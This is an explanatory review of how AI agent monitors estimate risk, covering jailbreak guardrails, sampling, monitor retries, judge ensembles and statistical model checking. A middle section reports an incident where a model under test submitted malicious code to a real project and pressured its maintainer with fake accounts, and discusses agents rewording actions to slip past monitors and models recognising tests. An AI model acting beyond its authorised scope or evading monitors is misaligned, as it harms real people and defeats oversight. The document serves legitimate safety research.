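As a live defence, the guardrail stops a reply when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Six kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training, succeeded 24% to 62% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-8B. With the largest version of the guardrail, which acted after ten tokens, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. Each rate comes from 100 harmful prompts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a guardrail that stopped every reply would have reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

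The method is fast (about 36 milliseconds per prediction for the largest version), but Huang and colleagues tested it on chat replies, not on agents with tools. The first ten tokens of a reply may indicate whether a chatbot is about to refuse, but not whether a backup of "output" exists, which an agent may discover only several steps later. The guardrail also needs the probabilities of the top 50 tokens, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

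### When the samples agree

Some methods measure how well the samples agree with each other instead of using a judge. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, builds such a test, which requires only being able to send questions to a system. The test sends each question several times (for example, ten), groups the answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by size. Taking the most frequent answer is called "self-consistency".

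Agreement among samples alone does not show that an answer is right. Suppose an agent has to decide which folder holds temporary files, and names the wrong one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 samples is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is wrong 98% of the time. More sampling identifies the agent's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

Mouzouni therefore adds a calibration set of questions with known answers and records the rank of the first acceptable answer to each. If the top answer is acceptable on m of n questions, the system's "reliability level" is m/(n + 1). This level ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a general-knowledge test to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. The method also uses conformal prediction to produce a set of top-ranked answers. With a chosen probability, this set either contains an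 acceptable answer or comes with a warning that the sampled answers may not include one.

The labels provide the evidence of correctness, and repeated sampling only makes the system's top answer more stable. The guarantee also requires the calibration questions and new ones to be exchangeable, and it is an average over questions, so a particular unanimous answer can still be wrong.

Mouzouni's tests used single questions, and agents are harder to assess by resampling. Two runs may delete the same folder with different commands, or issue the same command when only one has a backup, so grouping "equal" runs requires judging which differences matter. The labels would also have to record safety, because a run can reach the right answer and break a rule on the way.

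Replacing the labels with a language model's opinion would bring back judge error. In Mouzouni's experiments, a single call to a language-model judge approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers. Repeating the call can average out random variation in the verdict, but not a consistent tendency to approve.

### Varying the input instead

Resampling keeps the input fixed and lets the output vary. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) varies the input instead. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied it to two versions of BERT, a small language model, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. These classifiers always give the same scores for the same sentence, so repeating the input would reveal nothing.

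RoMA makes up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing words with others of similar meaning. It records the runner-up label's score for each variant, because the classifier's decision changes when the runner-up overtakes the original label. If the scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a standard transformation, RoMA can use that distribution to estimate how often a random variant would change the decision. The two classifiers kept the correct label with at least 50% confidence on 97.2% and 96.6% of variants. The scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one classifier and 75% with the other, and the statistical argument is weaker for the rest.

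Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks, and the results differed by no more than one percentage point. On larger networks, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. That is still far too slow to check each action of a running agent, so RoMA is better suited to testing before release.

An agent's behavior can vary between continuations of the same prompt and between different wordings of a request, and developers learn little about one kind of variation by testing the other. Suppose users phrase the clean-up request in ten equally common ways. Nine are harmless, but the tenth leads to a lost folder half the time, so the average risk is 5%. If a developer draws 160 continuations from one of the harmless wordings, all of them will be clean. Drawing 16 from each of the ten wordings would produce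 about eight failures and show which wording caused them.

### Retrying until the monitor approves

An agent that tries again after a monitor blocks its action is also resampling, but in this case the sample the monitor approves takes effect.

Suppose each proposal is bad with probability p. The monitor catches a bad proposal with probability d and wrongly blocks a good one with probability f. On any attempt, a bad action gets through with probability p(1 − d) and a good one with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Otherwise the monitor blocks the proposal and the agent tries again. If this continues until the monitor approves something, the executed action is bad with probability

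p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The following table uses a monitor that catches 80% of bad proposals and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones.

| Proposals that are bad | Bad action executed, one attempt then halt | Bad action executed, retry until approved | Average attempts when retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |

The two policies barely differ when bad proposals are rare. When 90% of proposals are bad, unlimited retries raise the chance of a bad action from 18% to 65%, even though the monitor's accuracy is unchanged. With a single attempt, the run would have halted 72.5% of the time, and those halts provided most of the protection. Stopping after three attempts limits the chance of a bad action to 41%.

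The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, with the same p, d and f, but real retries can be safer or riskier than this. An agent that learns why the monitor blocked it may choose a safer approach, which lowers p, or find a wording that the monitor doesn't detect, which lowers d. If the monitor is a fixed rule, a command it has blocked once will be blocked every time. If it is a language model whose verdict varies independently from call to call, an agent that submits the same bad command ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. A monitor can remove this advantage of repetition by storing its verdict and reusing it for identical commands in the same situation.

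A block is also evidence about the state the agent is in. Suppose that 10% of states are dangerous, with 90% of proposals bad, and that in the other states only 2% are bad. The monitor blocks 72.5% of proposals in dangerous states and 6.5% in the others. After one block, the probability that the agent is in a dangerous state rises from 10% to 55%. After two in a row, it is 93%.

Designers should therefore limit retries and count blocks across the whole task, so that repeated blocks lead to a halt or a human review. One retry recovers most of the good actions that the monitor blocked by mistake, while further retries mostly help agents in dangerous states. Anthropic's limit of three blocks in a row, described earlier, is a rule of this type. A monitor can also use resampling to measure p before anything runs. It draws several proposals and halts if many are bad, instead of executing the first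 one that passes.

### Replaying a real incident

After an incident, investigators can resample the agent to find out whether its behaviour was a rare accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Agents under test had acted against real people and organisations.

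In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a hacking exercise with internet access when it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise's scope in 9 of the 43 evaluation runs.

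*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes how the team varied the replays. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to fit within the model's context. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones. It then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would affect real people. The model resumed from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the tools and no internet connection.

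The team tested each model at nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications, with 25 runs per level, or 225 runs per model. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, which puts its true rate in that simulated state above 89% with 95% confidence. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 30%. Across ten models, the models continued the attack in 42% of the 2,250 runs, counting preparation for the attack as continuing it.

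Mythos 5's rate of 25 in 25 is much higher than the 9 in 43 from the original evaluation, partly because the runs started at different points. The 43 original runs began at the start of the exercise, while the replays began when the agent was already well into the attack, having created an account and posted a deceptive message to the maintainer. A risk estimate applies to the state from which the runs start.

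Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models about the situation directly. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. A monitor that asks an agent whether its plan is safe can therefore get a correct answer that does not predict what the agent will do.

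Anthropic's replays of the earlier incidents show that a single run can also make a model look safer than it is. One of its internal research models stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the other continuations, so its decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgement.

In another test, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. A developer who sampled only the first action after the reminder would have missed how quickly its effect faded.

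To see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, its rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But they were three runs of each of the 100 exercises, and counting each exercise once raises the limit to 3%.

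Both limits apply only to simulated exercises, and some models suspected they were in one. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so the team left it out of the main analysis of the incident. The newer Anthropic models attacked less but also recognised the exercise as an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

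## Do ensembles make a monitor more reliable?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or monitors into one judgement, which reduces errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. Suppose five language-model judges review the file-clearing agent's proposal to rename "output" to "build", and each judge misses 10% of dangerous actions. A majority vote will catch almost all dangerous actions if the judges miss different ones, but it will still miss 10% if they all miss the same ones.

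### Randomness and ignorance

A monitor's prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the monitor lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the second kind. After the rename, the agent may or may not delete the folder, because its next command is a random draw. Even a monitor with a perfect model of the agent could only give a probability. The monitor may also lack information about how the clean-up tool treats renamed folders, and more examples would remove that uncertainty.

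Several models that each predict a probability can separate the two. Suppose four models predict whether the rename will lead to a loss. If all four answer 50%, they agree that the outcome is a coin flip. If two answer 0% and two answer 100%, the average is still 50%, but now the models disagree about something that more data could resolve. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the standard formula for this split, which for an ensemble of k models becomes

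H(p̄) = (1/k) Σ H(p_i) + D

Here p_i is the prediction of model i, p̄ is the average prediction, and D is the disagreement. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty from 0 bits for a prediction of 0% or 100% to 1 bit for a prediction of 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both examples. It is all outcome randomness when the four models each predict 50%, and all disagreement when two predict 0% and two predict 100%.

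What an ensemble can reveal depends on its members:

- **Repeated calls to one judge** show how random the judge's own output is. They don't reveal its ignorance, because a single trained model has no other model to disagree with. A judge that doesn't know "output" holds the only copy of the results may approve the rename ten times out of ten.
- **Differently trained judges** can reveal ignorance through disagreement, but only where their gaps in knowledge differ.
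- **Next-state predictors** forecast what the controlled system will do, instead of judging an action. Each member predicts a range of next states. The width of that range reflects outcome randomness, and differences between members reflect ignorance.

### Predicting a robot's next state

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that guards a robot arm. The filter simulates each proposed movement with a learned next-state predictor and substitutes a safer movement if it predicts a failure. Such a predictor can be confidently wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one demonstration, a simulated car entered an unfamiliar danger zone, and the predictor's output showed the car reappearing somewhere safe. Seo et al. therefore trained an ensemble of predictors and made the filter treat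 strong disagreement between them as a failure.

In a simulated test of 1,000 attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20% with the ensemble. Another version did not separate ignorance from outcome randomness and treated both as danger. It failed slightly less often (18%) but intervened too often, leaving 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 8% for the version that separated them.

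*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) has since used disagreement in the same way. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be biased even in familiar situations, so the predictors can agree and still be wrong. A language-model agent's next state is also much harder to predict than the position of a block, because it can include any text or file.

### Calling the same judge again

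The benefit of repeated calls depends on how noisy the judge is, and measurements of that noise vary widely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero, and its verdict changed on 20% of the pairs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 agent runs eight times each. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so voting would rarely have changed the result.

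The noise is greatest near the threshold, as in Larsen's refusal study. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge's verdicts changed across five passes only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. A monitor can therefore save computation by repeating only the calls with scores close to its threshold.

As with samples from the agent, a majority vote over repeated calls to a judge settles on its most common verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Repeated calls also don't test whether the verdict changes when the prompt is reworded. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge can become more stable across repeated calls while becoming less stable across reworded prompts.

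### The limit on averaging

Suppose k members each give a score whose random error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the total score includes each member's variance once and the covariance of each pair twice:

k s² + k(k − 1) r s²

Dividing the total by k gives the average, which divides the variance by k²:

s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

The term (1 − r)/k is the part of the error that members do not share, and it shrinks as the ensemble grows. The term r stays the same regardless of the ensemble's size, so the variance cannot fall below r s². The table shows the typical error of the average if each member's typical error is 10 points.

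| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the first four extra members reduce the error by 2.8 points, and the next fifteen reduce it by only another 0.6. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every member underestimates the risk by 20 points, the average will too.

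### Voting rules

A majority of five judges misses a dangerous action when at least three of them miss it. If each judge misses 10% and their errors are independent, the probability is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.9%

Now suppose the five judges share half of their misses, so that all of them miss the same 5% of dangerous actions. On the other 95%, each judge misses independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The majority vote misses 0.13% of these actions, so its total miss rate is 5% + 0.95 × 0.13%, or 5.1%, nearly six times the rate with independent errors.

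A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever any judge does. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each judge also raises false alarms on 5% of safe actions and that the judges share false alarms in the same way as misses.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
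| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Any of five | 0.001% | 22.6% | 5.0% | 14.4% |

When the judges' errors are independent, the any-member rule, which blocks an action if any judge flags it, nearly eliminates misses but blocks more than a fifth of safe actions. When the judges share half of their errors, the rule misses almost as many dangerous actions as the majority rule and raises nearly six times as many false alarms.

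The any-member rule works better when the members check different things. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) paired a monitor that tracks the timing of events with one that reads the text and destination of outgoing reports. The report monitor alone let through two of six unsafe requests because it could not detect a missing or expired approval. The timing monitor could not detect forbidden text in a report. A majority vote between them would make little sense, since each misses violations that the other can detect.

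Averaging the scores can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that dangerous actions score 60 on average and safe ones 30, that each judge's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and that the threshold is 45. One judge gets 23% of each group wrong. The average of five judges gets 5% wrong if their errors are independent and 17% wrong if the correlation is 0.5. Unlike a vote, an average depends on how extreme each score is. With a threshold of 50, scores of 95, 45, 45, 45 and 45 trigger an alarm under averaging but not under majority voting. Scores of 0, 60, 60, 60 and 60 trigger one under majority voting but not under averaging, so an attacker who gets one judge to give a score of 0 can prevent an alarm even when the other four scores are above the threshold.

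### Shared errors in ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

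Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

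A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed together did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. A voter could therefore still have noticed some of these failures. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They do not claim that the method never works, only that it may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

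Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

### Shared errors in language models

Even language models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no public link between the two.

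Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is

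k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

which is the variance formula above turned upside down. For nine judges it gives 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Ambiguous questions do not fully explain why the panel was worth so few votes. It was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly improved the results. The task was language comprehension, so the size of the correlation may differ when judges assess agents' actions.

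Correlations can be even higher for forecasts, which resemble risk estimates more closely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such forecasts would reduce their typical random error by only 8%.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions and every pair misses 1% together, so their pairwise correlations are zero. All three may still miss as much as 1% together, ten times the 0.1% expected if they were fully independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap across 67 language models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model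 based on pairwise correlations. No voting or routing system that chooses among the models' answers can solve those problems.

Developers should therefore count how often all members miss the same dangerous case, using labelled examples that no member was trained on. The bound from clean runs also applies to this count. If 59 independent dangerous cases produce no joint miss, the joint miss rate could still be almost 5%.

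Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined whether accuracy or diversity matters more when choosing a second judge. For two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The study tested 15 open models on five datasets, reading answers from the models' internal activity as well as their text. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but how often both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly. Under the formula, improving accuracy can reduce shared errors more than lowering correlation does. For two judges with 10% error rates, the same fall in correlation reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation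 at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 7% reduces shared errors to 2.8%.

### When to escalate disagreement

A monitor can also consult a human or run a slower, more careful check when its judges disagree. Kohli's results suggest that this would catch many errors but require many reviews. The panel was 90.9% accurate on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% accurate on the other 681. Escalating every split vote would send 68% of the items to a human, including about 90% of those the panel got wrong. The remaining 29 errors would pass because the judges were unanimous. If the judges had made errors independently, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items, instead of 9.1%.

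For yes-or-no verdicts, escalating every split vote misses the same dangerous actions as the any-member rule, because both rules let an action proceed only if every member approves it. But with escalation, a false alarm from one member leads to a review instead of a block. Judges should also vote before seeing each other's reasoning. Lin and colleagues warn that one confident mistake can otherwise spread through the group, and that perfectly correlated votes provide no more information than a single vote.

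Contradictions can reveal some errors that judges share, even when the right answer is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues give two judges a statement and its opposite, such as "the folder has a backup" and "the folder has no backup". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. The researchers also trained a detector to find claims that two models had wrongly accepted. Given one wrongly and one correctly accepted claim, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious (guessing would achieve 50%) 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones.

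### Is stated confidence a better warning?

When all members agree, a monitor might still look at how confident they are. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence predicts failure. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that it would complete its task. Two models answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require several searches, with a limit of six steps per question. Two other models did 512 and 416 runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

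| Task and model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 observations. An average over the whole run can hide this pattern, because early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence.

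The team also compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence ranked a successful run above a failed one 53% of the time, and the step number did so 76% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 29%, which is worse than guessing, and 77%. The step number worked well because failing runs tended to use up their 50 steps. On HotpotQA, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, and the results for Qwen were inconclusive. Adjusting the confidence scores to match past success rates corrected their average level but did not make them better at predicting which runs would fail.

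In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the models' average confidence in the first wrong action was also high, at about 85%. The first error came between a fifth and about a third of the way through, and no more than 10% of those runs succeeded.

These agents were judging their own work, and the long runs used fairly small models, so separate monitors may do better. The study did not test ensembles, but if several monitors become overconfident at the same stage of a run, their average estimate will be overconfident too. Developers can check for this by comparing each monitor's estimates with actual outcomes, separately for early and late steps.

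## How does statistical model checking estimate the chance of a violation?

Statistical model checking samples runs of a system to estimate or test the probability that it meets a formal requirement. A developer can use it to work out how many runs are needed to support a claim such as "the file-clearing agent's risk is below 1%". When the system includes a language model, there is often too little time between two actions to sample that many runs. Some monitors therefore learn a simplified model of the agent in advance and look up the risk in it. A lookup takes milliseconds, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about the agent, and sampling more runs can't correct those assumptions if they are wrong.

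### A requirement with a probability in it

An ordinary safety requirement, such as "no file is permanently lost without the user's agreement", is either true or false of a finished run. A probabilistic requirement limits how often runs may break an ordinary requirement, for example "the chance that a run loses a file within 50 steps is below 1%". The step limit is needed so that every sampled run gets a yes-or-no result.

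For requirements with such a limit, the method needs only runs of the system. Legay and Delahaye point out in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) that the tester need not know how the system works inside or assume that its next step depends only on its current state. This suits language models, whose next action depends on all the text so far.

Statistical model checking requires every choice in the system to have a probability, because otherwise there is no distribution to sample from. An attacker who picks the agent's inputs does not follow a fixed distribution, so a result from 1,000 runs on typical requests gives no upper bound on the chance of a violation when someone deliberately chooses the worst request.

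### Estimating the risk

A tester can check the requirement by estimating the risk to within a chosen error e. Let d be the probability that the estimate misses by more than e. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives

P(|r̂ − r| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for the number of runs n gives

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

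| Error e | Runs needed for d = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |
| 0.2 points | 461,110 |

Increasing precision takes many more runs than increasing confidence. For an error of 10 percentage points, reducing d from 0.05 to 0.001 roughly doubles the number of runs, from 185 to 381. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

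An error of one percentage point is too coarse for a 1% requirement, since an estimate of 0.9% would be compatible with a true risk of 1.9%. An error of 0.2 points would be more useful, but the formula then requires almost half a million runs. The number is so large because the formula holds for any true risk, including 50%, where results vary most. If the true risk is near 1%, about 9,500 runs should give the same precision, based on the standard error formula.

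### Testing which side of a threshold the risk is on

A monitor often only has to determine whether the risk is above or below a threshold. If the first 20 continuations all lose the folder, drawing thousands more is unnecessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test draws one continuation at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide.

No test of reasonable length can tell a risk of 9.99% from one of 10.01%. The tester therefore sets an indifference region, a band around the threshold inside which either answer is acceptable. With a threshold of 10% and a region from 8% to 12%, the test works as follows:

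1. Set up two hypotheses: the risk is at most 8% ("low"), or it is at least 12% ("high").
2. Choose the error rates. Let α be the chance of answering "high" when the risk is 8%, and β the chance of answering "low" when it is 12%. Both are 5% here.
3. Start a score at zero. After each run, add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 12% than at 8%. A violation adds ln(0.12/0.08), or 0.405. A clean run adds ln(0.88/0.92), or −0.044.
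4. Answer "high" if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is 2.94, and "low" if it reaches ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −2.94. Otherwise, draw another run.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes the test in this logarithmic form. One violation offsets about nine clean runs. Eight violations in a row are enough for the test to return "high", and 67 clean runs in a row are enough for it to return "low". After 3 violations and 20 clean runs, the score is 0.33, so the test continues.

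Wald's approximation estimates the average number of runs in the test by dividing the expected final score by the average change per run. If the true risk is 30%, the average change is 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.044, or about 0.09, and the score reaches 2.94 after about 33 runs. If the true risk is 10%, the average change is almost zero, and the score moves up and down for many runs before the test ends.

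| True risk | Average number of runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83 | Almost always "low" |
| 5% | 134 | Almost always "low" |
| 8% | 313 | "Low" 95% of the time |
| 10% | 480 | "High" about 54% of the time |
| 12% | 278 | "High" 95% of the time |
| 30% | 33 | Almost always "high" |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 600 runs, whatever the true risk. The sequential test therefore saves the most runs when the state is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Near the threshold it saves few, and a single test can need far more runs than the average. If the region is halved in width, to 9–11%, the average number of runs at a true risk of 10% rises from 480 to about 1,900.

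The answer "low" is only evidence that the risk is below 12%, so a developer who must not accept a risk above 10% should put the upper edge of the region at 10%. For the 1% requirement, a test with a region from 0.5% to 1.5% would require at least 292 clean runs in a row to return "low", close to the 299 in the earlier table.

Wald's two stopping values are approximations, but the actual error rates are usually lower than intended. Legay and Delahaye give an example with intended error rates of 20% and 10%, where 10,000 simulated tests produced rates of no more than 17.5% and 8.2%. Improvised stopping rules are less reliable. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run, and stops as soon as it excludes 10%, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to stop on a fluke.

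### The cost with a language model in the loop

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (July 2026), measured how the resources needed for statistical model checking change when part of the system is a language model. They used a classic simulation of segregation, in which simple agents on a grid move away if too few of their neighbours are like them. In a second version, a small language model made that judgement for one agent, and the rest of the simulation stayed the same.

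The checker estimated the share of contented agents at each of 60 steps, with a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Twenty simulations were enough both with and without the language model, because the outcome varied little. They took about 2 seconds without the model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with it. Each simulation with the model called it 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

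At that speed, with one run at a time, the 33-run test above would take about four hours and the 480-run test two and a half days. Estimating a risk to within one percentage point with 18,445 runs would take 95 days. Developers can shorten the wait by running samples in parallel on faster hardware, but they still pay for every call.

In the experiment's preliminary checks, the two smallest models sometimes got stuck and never completed their answer. Discarding such runs will bias the estimate if the agent gets stuck more often in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Counting stuck runs as violations is the cautious choice.

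A monitor watching a live system usually has only one run. Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky, in *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, divide that run into samples and check how often one event follows another. For the file-clearing agent, each proposed deletion could be a sample, and the monitor would count how often the agent asks the user before deleting. A sliding window keeps only recent samples, so that older ones don't hide a change in behaviour. Like counting the delivery robot's trips, this method requires behaviour that repeats. It measures how often the agent usually asks, not the risk of the deletion it is proposing now.

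### Looking up the risk in a learned model

A developer can run the agent many times beforehand and use the results to learn a Markov chain, the type of model that Fischer's monitor builds. The developer can then estimate the risk for the current state without waiting for new samples. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) compares several ways of learning such models and then calculating probabilities from them.

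Suppose that past runs of the file-clearing agent produced these transition probabilities:

| Current state | To "checking files" | To "folder renamed" | To "finished safely" | To "file lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking files | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Folder renamed | 50% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

The risk in each state is the average of the risks in the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities. The risk is 1 in "file lost" and 0 in "finished safely". Writing r_c for the risk while checking files and r_n for the risk after a rename gives two equations:

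r_c = 0.1 r_c + 0.2 r_n

r_n = 0.5 r_c + 0.3

Solving them gives a risk of 7.5% while the agent is checking files and 33.75% after a rename. The second figure is higher than the 30% chance of losing a file in the next step, because an agent that returns to checking files may rename a folder again. The monitor stores both numbers, and at runtime it only has to identify the agent's state.

### How ProbGuard works

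*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor built on this principle. Huang et al.'s guardrail has the same name but is unrelated. Three of ProbGuard's four authors also wrote AgentSpec, but unlike AgentSpec, ProbGuard tries to predict a violation several steps ahead.

Developers start by writing predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each possible combination of true and false values is one abstract state. Developers also exclude impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

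ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot left the state "stove off, robot in kitchen" 184 times, and 31 of those times it turned the stove on, a probability of 16.85%. Some possible transitions may never occur in a small sample, and a plain count would treat them as impossible. ProbGuard therefore smooths the counts by adding one to each permitted transition:

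P(next state j | current state i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

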